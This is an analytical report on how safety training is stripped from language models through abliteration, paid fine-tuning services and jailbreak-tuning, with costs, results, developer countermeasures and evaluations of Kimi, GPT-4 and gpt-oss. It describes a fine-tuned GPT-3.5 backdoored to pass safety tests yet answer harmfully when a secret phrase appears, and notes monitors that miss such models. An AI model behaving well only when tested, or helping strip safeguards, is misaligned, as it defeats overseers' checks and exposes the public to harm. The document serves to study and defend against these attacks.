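| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 80% → 58% |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 89% → 74% |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 93% → 70% |
| 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 97% → 84% |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 97% → 92% |

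The score after fine-tuning rises with each increase in model size, because larger models contain more knowledge. Testing the released versions would not have shown this, since four of the five scored close to zero.

The last column shows damage that multiple-choice tests miss. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP didn't change, but the quality of its trivia answers fell by 23 points. This casts some doubt on Lermen and colleagues' claim that their method left general performance intact, since they checked it only with multiple-choice tests. Larger models lost less quality, with the 405-billion-parameter model falling by 5 points. Abliterated models wrote about as well as the originals.

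The researchers conclude that the gap widens with scale. This is broadly right, but the growth is uneven. The gap in the table is slightly smaller for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model than for its 8-billion one, because the larger model already answered 18% of the harmful questions before fine-tuning. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of them as released, and fine-tuning lowered its score. Larger Qwen models had a wider gap partly because they refused more before fine-tuning. Their scores after fine-tuning were about the same at 32 and 72 billion parameters.

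Random guessing gets a quarter of WMDP questions right, so a model that knew nothing and never refused would score 0.25. Multiplying the two measurements also assumes that a model is as accurate on a dangerous question as on a related exam question, which may well be too generous. The largest Llama's score of 0.68 doesn't measure how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people using the model with people using ordinary sources.

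Dombrowski and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could remove refusals by accident. They trained the models on 1,000 answers that had all been rated safe, many of them explicit refusals. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with harmful biology questions from 0% to 86%, higher than after the deliberately harmful training. A company that adapts an open model for its customers could therefore weaken the model's refusals unintentionally and then publish the result.

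Undoing safety training costs somewhat more for larger models. To fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the team needed a compressed copy and a server with eight high-end processors, so Volkov's prices don't apply to models of that size. The researchers expected that better support for compressed models would let them work on models with over a trillion parameters, a size that open models such as Kimi K2.5 have since reached. Both model families they studied had only ordinary safety training, with nothing designed to resist tampering.

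## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: safety lost through paid fine-tuning

Llama's refusals were cheap to remove partly because Meta had published the weights. OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but in 2023 it began selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers soon found that a customer could use this service to get a private version of a closed model that rarely refused requests.

### How a fine-tuning service works

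A business that wants a model to sort complaints or always answer in a certain format can upload a file of sample requests, each paired with the answer it wants, and pick a model to train. The developer trains a copy of that model on the file, keeps the copy on its own servers and gives the business a name to use when sending it requests. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

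The customer never receives any weights. A Gemini model tuned on Google Cloud combines the original model with a set of newly learned parameters. These resemble the LoRA add-ons that people make for Llama, except that Google keeps the parameters.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the training as a search for the change to the weights that minimises a sum:

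$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the safety-tuned model, Δθ for the change to them, and *m* for the number of examples. Each example has background instructions *s<sub>i</sub>*, a request *u<sub>i</sub>* and a desired answer *a<sub>i</sub>*. The sum is small when the model gives all the desired answers a high probability. It has no term for keeping the model's old refusals, so they survive only if the change happens not to affect them.

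### Ten examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and the smallest Llama 2-Chat model. They tested both on 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
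|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with nothing openly harmful in them (best result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca's instruction data | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another general instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because the team used different background instructions with each dataset, and kept them the same before and after training.

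Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. As with the Llama prices, this excludes the researchers' time and the data, which they took from a published collection. After training, the model mostly stopped refusing. The examples did not overlap with the test, so it had not simply memorised ten bad answers.

The last two rows matter more to ordinary customers. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, and nobody compiled them to weaken a model. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school pupils and trusts the developer's safety training to carry over. If fine-tuning removes some of the refusals, the company may not find out until a pupil gets a harmful answer.

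### GPT-4 and 340 examples

GPT-4 refused more reliably than earlier models, and some people expected it to resist fine-tuning better too. Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested this in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), as part of an OpenAI project that let outsiders attack the model and report what they found. They trained GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests with compliant answers. A version of Llama 2 with its refusals removed wrote the answers, so a weaker unfiltered model that anyone could run helped make a stronger one.

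The original GPT-4 gave useful help with 4 of 59 test requests that broke OpenAI's rules (6.8%), while the fine-tuned version helped with 56 (94.9%). Three of the four requests the original helped with were borderline, such as one for an article promoting gambling. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers did little damage to GPT-4's other abilities. Its score on MMLU fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and the largest drop on any of five standard tests was three points.

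The 95% figure somewhat overstates how compliant the model became, because the test requests came from the same pool as the training requests. The researchers also wrote 16 harder requests on subjects such as malware. The fine-tuned model answered 10 immediately and refused the other 6 until the researchers had prepared it with some further conversation. The same approach did not work on the original GPT-4.

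Zhan and colleagues put the cost of removing GPT-4's safety training through fine-tuning at under $245, most of it for writing and checking the data. The training itself accounts for about $63, which is a guess because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public or have a price for it. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI began to filter some harmful training requests, but their dataset still got through when they wrote the paper.

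*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports a stricter filter: OpenAI's service rejected openly harmful datasets for GPT-4. It accepted harmless ones, but fine-tuning on them raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. This loss of safety was far greater than the one Alpaca's data caused in GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the two teams used different test requests.

### Jailbreak-tuning in 2025

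Developers have retired most of these models and improved their screening, so the 2023 results say little about whether the newer services were safe. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, tested the strongest models that customers could fine-tune at the time:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the small versions of both, and GPT-4
- from Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash
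- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers on its Bedrock service

The researchers, most of them at FAR.AI, got their training data past the screening at OpenAI and Bedrock. Google's Vertex AI did not screen the data.

Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to comply with a particular jailbreak, instead of only training it on harmful answers. The team scored the results with StrongREJECT, a test of 60 harmful requests that rates each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and specific, convincing answers score higher than vague ones. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on harmful examples alone. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning reached 0.8 or more, with similar results on all three companies' models. Without any training, several strong jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

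A training job cost about $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. Once the method existed, applying it to GPT-4.1 took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in all. Some newer models were easier to change than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much more susceptible than 1.5 Flash. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU kept roughly their original scores, while GPT-4.1 mini's score fell somewhat.

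StrongREJECT does not check whether an answer is correct, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that once every model complies with almost everything, the model's capability is what matters. They conclude that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model should assume they are also releasing its "evil twin", with the same abilities and no safeguards.

That claim is about right for open-weight models but too strong for closed ones, because the fine-tuned copy stays on the developer's servers and works only as long as the developer allows. It still fairly describes what a customer could get for $50 in 2025, before anyone noticed.

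### Why harmless training erodes refusals

It is less obvious why training on Alpaca and Dolly weakens a model's safety than why training on harmful answers does. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may upset a balance between helping and refusing. A more specific reason may be that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Nearly every answer in an ordinary dataset begins by helping, so fine-tuning pushes the model towards the helpful openings it needs to avoid when a request is harmful.

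Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the damage to safety comes from the fine-tuning process or from the data. They had a small Llama 3 model write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained one copy of the model on those answers and another on the original ones. The copy trained on its own answers ended up much less harmful than the other, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning.

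So the loss of safety comes mainly from the difference between the training answers and what the model would have written itself. This may also explain why FAR.AI's team could weaken Llama's refusals using only safe answers, which were presumably not in Llama's own style. Fraser and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the format of harmless examples affects how much safety a model loses.

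The paper describes its two models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the base versions. If the experiment used the base versions, some of the rise in harmful answers may come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

### Scores that change between runs

The same researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that affects things like the order of the examples. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the small Llama trained on Dolly fulfilled 73% after one run and 82% after another. Scores also varied when they tested a single fine-tuned model several times, and they varied more than the original model's did.

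Most studies in this field train each model once. A jump from 1.8% to 88.8% is far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences in Qi's table are less certain. Dolly may not damage Llama 2's safety any less than Alpaca does, since the gap is four points, and a hundred harmful examples may be no worse than ten for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When a defence seems to lower the share of harmful answers by five points, the random seed could also explain the drop.

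When a company fine-tunes a model for its customers, a safety test of last month's version is therefore weak evidence about this month's, even if the company used the same training file for both.

### What the developer still controls

Someone can remove Llama's safety training at home without involving anyone else, but a customer of a fine-tuning service has to give the developer the data, let it run the training and send it every later request. The developer can step in at any of these points.

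The first check is to scan the training data for harmful content. In March 2025 Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, was scanning each training file and cancelling the job, without charge, if it found too much. How much this catches depends on the scanner. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful instructions through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17. The screening in OpenAI's fine-tuning service stopped none of the examples, while GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100. GPT-4 did not flag the ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them, a correct result based on their content alone. Screening also requires the developer to inspect files that customers may want to keep confidential.

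A developer can also add refusals to the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that scored 5 fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca's data the drop was smaller, from 31.8% to about 20%. In both cases the model was still much less safe than before fine-tuning.

After training, the developer can test the model before the customer can use it. OpenAI scores each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers fail in any category, it blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft ran a similar test. This looks like the better check, since it measures the model's behaviour instead of guessing it from the dataset. However, a model can learn to behave well in tests and still be harmful. Qi and colleagues trained a version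 of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of plain requests, close to the original's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of the same requests when they included a secret phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would probably approve the model.

Classifiers that scan requests and answers while people use the model don't have this weakness, because fine-tuning changes only the model's weights. Strict classifiers could therefore keep malware written by a model stripped of its safety training from reaching the customer. In the 2025 tests, harmful answers did reach the researchers, so any such classifiers the companies were running were not strict enough.

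The developer can also close the account or delete the tuned model, but only after someone notices the problem, and this doesn't undo harm already done. Still, the developer can withdraw every tuned copy at once. It can also limit fine-tuning to customers it has vetted, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their strongest cybersecurity models.

### Which models customers can still tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its schedule, it stopped accepting customers who had never fine-tuned a model on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and everyone else will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the model they are based on, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027.

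The service already excluded OpenAI's best models. In June 2026 customers could train only the GPT-4.1 family on sample answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a second method, in which the customer supplies a way of scoring answers and the model learns to score higher, but it was available only for o4-mini, an older reasoning model. OpenAI has given no reason for the closure. Safety, cost or a lack of demand may have contributed. The schedule covers only "self-serve" fine-tuning, so large customers could still make private arrangements.

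Anthropic has offered much less fine-tuning access than OpenAI. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In June 2026, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. A customer who removed its safety training would have a model several generations behind Mythos 5.

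By contrast, at the end of 2025 Google Cloud customers could train Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, on their own examples. By August 2026 they could also tune Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite with reinforcement learning, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Fewer customers may be able to train the newer models on examples. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked for permission to train 3.1 Flash-Lite this way and described the feature as a restricted preview, though one customer's understanding is weak evidence.

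Google's guides to both methods cover file sizes, regions and prices but mention no safety check on the data or the tuned model. Google may run checks that it doesn't advertise, and may have added some since Murphy and colleagues found none on Vertex AI in 2025. Reinforcement tuning would need a different kind of check, because the customer supplies a scoring rule instead of answers, and a scan for harmful text could miss a rule that rewards compliance with harmful requests.

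## Kimi K2.5 and K3: open models near the frontier

Customers of a fine-tuning service can rarely train a company's best model, and the company can withdraw the models they fine-tune. The strongest models that outsiders can keep and change are the large open-weight ones. Several come from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. Kimi K2, published in 2025, and its successor, K2.5, each have about a trillion parameters. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

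The open models in earlier studies of removing safety training were much smaller, with at most 405 billion parameters. The Kimi models also have a different internal design, so a method that works on Llama might fail on them. The evidence suggests that removal is still cheap for models of up to a trillion parameters, but there is less evidence than for Llama, and some of it is weak.

### Two attempts on K2.5

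*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) compared the model with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and tested how easily someone could remove its refusals. Removal reportedly cost under $500 and took about ten hours, and the refusal rate fell from 100% to 5%. These figures come from a second-hand summary, so they deserve less confidence than the Llama results.

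A one-person experiment from early 2026 makes a cost of that order believable. A former financial trader who had been studying AI safety for about a month spent $650 on rented processors, much of it on mistakes, and estimated that repeating the work would cost at most $150.

The experimenter first tried the cheapest approach, which leaves the weights unchanged and pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. This reduced the share of K2.5's English answers that were biased towards the Chinese government from about half to 7%. It worked much less well against refusals. K2.5 answered the HarmBench requests in detail only after the experimenter also manipulated the model's input.

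The experimenter's explanation, which is a guess, was that Moonshot had deliberately and separately added the political bias to the English answers, whereas refusals of harmful requests come from many sources, including explicit safety training and general training in being pleasant. This fits the finding that different types of refusal have different directions.

This left the weights unchanged, so strictly speaking it did not produce a stripped model. The difference matters little to someone running a private copy, who controls the activations and input in every conversation.

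### A model made of experts

The older Llama models use every weight to produce each token. Kimi models use a design called mixture of experts, in which most layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. K2.5 has 384 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token, plus one that is always active. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, or roughly 3%.

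This design keeps down the price of removing refusals, because the computing needed for each token is closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model than a trillion-parameter one. But the whole model still has to fit in memory, which in the K2.5 experiment took five high-end processors, at $18 an hour.

Editing is also more awkward. If the behaviour depends on many experts, changing a few affects only the tokens that pass through them, and the others may compensate. Moonshot also stores K2.5's experts in a compressed form that existing editing programs weren't designed for. The experimenter noted that the largest models people had stripped with a popular automatic program were about a fifth of K2.5's size and still seemed to refuse around 30% of requests.

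These are good reasons to expect more trouble with a larger model, but they are weaker evidence that its size protects it, since one person's early difficulties may have been due to the software available that month.

### Size and refusals in 24 models

In July 2026, *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) directly compared 24 open-weight models from ten developers by applying one standard form of abliteration to each. The models ranged from 0.6 billion parameters to Kimi K2's one trillion. All three researchers work for Cracken AI, a security firm that wants a model for authorised break-in tests, so they had a commercial interest in the abliteration succeeding.

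They weren't trying to remove every refusal. They wanted K2 to help with hacking and to go on refusing other harmful requests, so they looked for the part of the refusal signal specific to cybersecurity. They then tested the edited model on their own set of requests and on a set compiled from public tests:

| Test | Subject | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Cybersecurity | 100% | 7% |
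| | Privacy violation | 100% | 44% |
| | Illegal goods | 100% | 56% |
| | Violence | 100% | 75% |
| | Misinformation | 100% | 88% |
| | Explicit content | 100% | 100% |
| Public | Cybercrime | 88% | 51% |
| | Misinformation | 98% | 74% |
| | Harassment | 88% | 74% |
| | Chemical and biological | 100% | 88% |
| | Copyright | 50% | 40% |
| | Illegal activities | 91% | 85% |

The public test gives a better idea of how far the change extends than the paper's headline result, a fall from 100% to 7%. K2 still refused about half of the public test's cybercrime requests. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that an edited model complied most readily with requests similar to those they had used to find the signal, and less readily as requests became less similar. Their own test presumably resembled those requests more closely than the public one did.

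The edit was also less selective than the team hoped. Along with the refusals about hacking, it removed more than half of K2's refusals about privacy and almost half of those about illegal goods. The model could still look almost unchanged in a safety test made up mainly of questions about explicit content or biological weapons.

The team was trying to keep most of K2's refusals, so the 51% refusal rate doesn't show that they are hard to remove. Other people have published versions of K2 without that restraint, and the paper reports that these refuse between 0% and 20% of requests in every subject. Someone has therefore removed a trillion-parameter model's refusals fairly thoroughly, and anyone with the hardware can run the result.

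Across the 24 models, size did not predict how many refusals the edit removed. The overall refusal rate fell by up to 22.8 percentage points for K2 but did not fall for Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Within one Qwen family, it fell by 38.9 points for the model with 8 billion parameters and by 1.4 points for the one with 14 billion. Hadetskyi and colleagues put the two largest models, K2 and DeepSeek-V3, in their most susceptible group, and both are mixtures of experts.

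The team found that K2's refusal signal was spread over many layers and experts, so the narrow edit that had worked on older models was no longer enough. Editing more of the model solved the problem. On average, mixture-of-experts models lost somewhat fewer refusals than ordinary models, but the two groups overlapped a great deal.

The researchers consider the type of safety training the best predictor of how many refusals a model loses. Models trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers lost the most, typically about 30 points. Those trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to a request, typically lost 5 to 8. This evidence is suggestive at best, because every GRPO model in the study came from Alibaba and the difference could come from something else the company does. The Qwen model that lost 38.9 points was also trained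 with GRPO.

Models in the resistant group resisted only this one edit. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced programs can remove refusals from models such as Mistral Large, though this removes refusals on every subject at once. That makes the result less useful to a security firm that wants to remove refusals selectively, but it doesn't hinder someone who wants an unfiltered model.

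The project used about 600 processor-hours for all 24 models, each at six strengths. At $3.50 an hour, roughly what the K2.5 experimenter paid for the same type of processor, that comes to $2,100 for computing alone. The largest models must have used more than an equal share of the hours, but with a total that small, no single model can have cost much.

### Do newer models hold on to their refusals?

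K2.5 and K3 are newer and larger than most of these models, and people who make stripped models have claimed that recent releases resist the original form of abliteration. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim in November on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families. He made the same number of attempts on each model, set the same limit on how much the edit could disturb it, and had a separate model judge its answers to 972 harmful requests.

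With methods based on a refusal direction, the newer model in each pair kept between 1 point less and 37 points more of its refusals than the older one. With a newer method that doesn't look for a direction, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. The only increase clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs was Olmo's with the direction-based methods. Gemma's apparent increase came entirely from a set of requests for malicious code. On the public tests, the newer Gemma model lost more refusals than the older one.

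Some newer models are harder to strip of safety training with a given method and a limited number of attempts, but a patient person could keep trying. Young ran the newer method only once per model, so the comparisons between methods are tentative. His largest models had 32 billion parameters, so the study is better evidence about the effect of model generation than of size.

It also helps in judging the 24-model comparison, in which Hadetskyi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. Young found that phrase counts were right on average but differed from the judge's count by about 7 points for a typical model. An error of that size could make it hard to tell a slightly susceptible model from a resistant one, but it could not explain a fall from 100% to 7%.

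### What removal costs in quality

Removing refusals had little effect on the models' exam scores. Hadetskyi and colleagues gave their models a shortened MMLU before and after editing. DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, at 2.8 points, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.6. The researchers conclude that the edit does not affect general capabilities. That conclusion goes too far, because FAR.AI's team had already found fine-tuned models whose multiple-choice scores held steady while their written answers got worse.

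The damage can also take a form that no exam would reveal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for changes in judgement on a task unrelated to refusing. He compared a 26-billion-parameter Gemma and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen with a publicly available abliterated version of each. All four models read the same analysts' notes and debates about 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange and bet on whether each share would rise or fall. Each model made five bets per share for each of 18 weeks of market data, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

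The abliterated models were more optimistic. The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had registered this prediction in advance. He calculated the uncertainty week by week, and both differences were much larger than he would expect from chance. The abliterated models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when he asked them to criticise their own decisions.

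Their stated confidence rose by 0.109 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell by 0.008 for Gemma, so removing refusals doesn't always make a model more confident. Neither the original nor the edited models showed any skill at predicting the market, so the extra optimism reflected a change in inclination, not ability.

Both edited models still followed instructions well and always answered in the required format. The edited Qwen did as well as the original on every check. When asked what event would change its answer, the edited Gemma gave a concrete price or level 85% of the time, down from 95% before the edit.

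It is less certain that abliteration in general causes these shifts. One publisher made both edited models and describes its own method as crude. Another of its releases, a Qwen with 27 billion parameters, scored more than 5.5 points below the original on TruthfulQA. More careful editing might do less harm. The edited Gemma also came with an outdated file for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the correct file. Anyone who used the model as supplied could easily have blamed the edit for problems caused by the file.

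This evidence doesn't show that damage grows with size. Fafuła's models are about a thirtieth as large as K2.5, and FAR.AI's fine-tuned Llamas showed the opposite trend, with the largest losing the least quality. No one seems to have tested a stripped trillion-parameter model on long written answers or tasks with many steps, where small errors can accumulate.

Removing a model's refusals can make it much more compliant without making it much more capable. Young cites an experiment in which a simple edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment he cites, coding models with their refusals removed agreed to plant flaws in software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. The original model's capability therefore matters more than the last few points of its refusal rate, and K3 is much more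 capable than the models in most of these studies.

### K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested its hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before anyone outside Moonshot could download the model.

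One test, called The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker who already has a way in must complete 32 steps in order, which the agencies estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. They gave K3 ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the best open-weight model for hacking as of June, reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

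The second test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws also used to test Mythos 5 and Astra. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never exploited a flaw fully enough to run its own code, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 is well below the leading models but could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. That success is less alarming because the sample is small, nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure that a way through existed. Still, before K3, the only publicly released models to have completed the attack were four closed ones, whose developers can cut off abusive customers.

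The agencies switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. They reported no need to do this with K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network.

For hacking, then, the cost of removing K3's refusals may hardly matter, because the model was willing to attempt these attacks as Moonshot supplied it. The tests took place in a simulated setting, so K3 might still decline a request that plainly described a crime. They also covered only cybersecurity, so they don't measure how firmly K3 refuses to help with, say, a biological weapon.

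### K3 since July

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, along with a 47-page technical report that covers the systems needed to run the model. Companies that sell access to language models and have yearly revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement to use K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Such terms can restrain a large business, but like Meta's licence for LLaMA, they don't stop criminals.

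The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of American models, including Claude Fable 5. If they are right, some of a closed model's abilities reached the public through distillation, without anyone stealing its weights. Claims that K3 matched Fable 5 need qualifying, because K3 did far worse than the best American models at hacking in the government tests.

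By early August, people were offering files they described as K3 with its refusals removed. Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how often those versions refuse or how well they work. The results for K2 and K2.5 make it likely that K3's safety training can be removed too, but K3 is almost three times their size, and far fewer people have the hardware to try.

The self-published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came closer to testing the published weights by themselves. It compared K3 on Moonshot's service, with Moonshot's filter active, to the official weights on another company's servers with no such filter. But K3 reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service. Any difference in the results could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host, so the audit can't show how much of K3's caution is in the weights.

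For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed material about hacking from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general coding skill, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available for download.

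Abliteration can't restore the skills that this kind of filtering removes, because it only stops a model from refusing to use skills it already has. A user would have to teach K3.1 Pro the missing ones. But nobody has independently checked Moonshot's scores, and a fall of 9.5 points leaves most of the ability in place. Moonshot itself says K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than the model it replaced.

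## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance: making removal harder or less useful

An open-weight developer can limit what a stripped model can do by leaving hacking material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model would become if someone stripped it and trained it for harm. Other researchers have also tried to train weights so that later changes to them don't work well.

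### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of earlier open models such as Gemma and Llama 3 had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, which measures only the model as published.

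The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost several million dollars at ordinary rental prices, so the attacker could afford a fair part of the original training. Palisade spent only a few dollars on computing to strip Llama 3 of its safety training.

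The researchers removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the model card, OpenAI adds that it has made helpful-only versions of other recent models in the same way, including ChatGPT agent, which is a plainer admission than any in its 2026 statements about "reduced" refusals.

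The team also trained one version for biology and another for hacking. It didn't train one for a third danger, AI that improves itself, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level of that ability.

The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model at the "High" level gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

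Biology training raised the scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at using a web browser. One of the four tests has long questions about each stage of creating a biological threat. The published gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. Another test has questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures that scientists carried out themselves and that aren't available online. OpenAI gave this test to 12 experts and set the threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4%, which no model reached.

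The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other open models or given them a browser. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. The comparison therefore overstates the danger gpt-oss added.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, also tested the biology version. Wallace and colleagues report that on SecureBio's automated tests the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The model card, which also covers longer design tasks and manual probing, puts it below o3 in reliability and depth. Both accounts can be right if the model was better at test questions than at longer tasks.

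Training for hacking achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 challenges from security competitions and tested it on harder, professional ones. The gain was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The published gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

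### The decision to publish

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. OpenAI then published the weights of the original models but kept the trained versions private.

METR, SecureBio and another outside expert, Daniel Kang, had reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One of the urgent recommendations it declined was to use better supporting software for the model in all the tests. OpenAI expected little gain from this, but leaving it out makes the results slightly less of a worst case.

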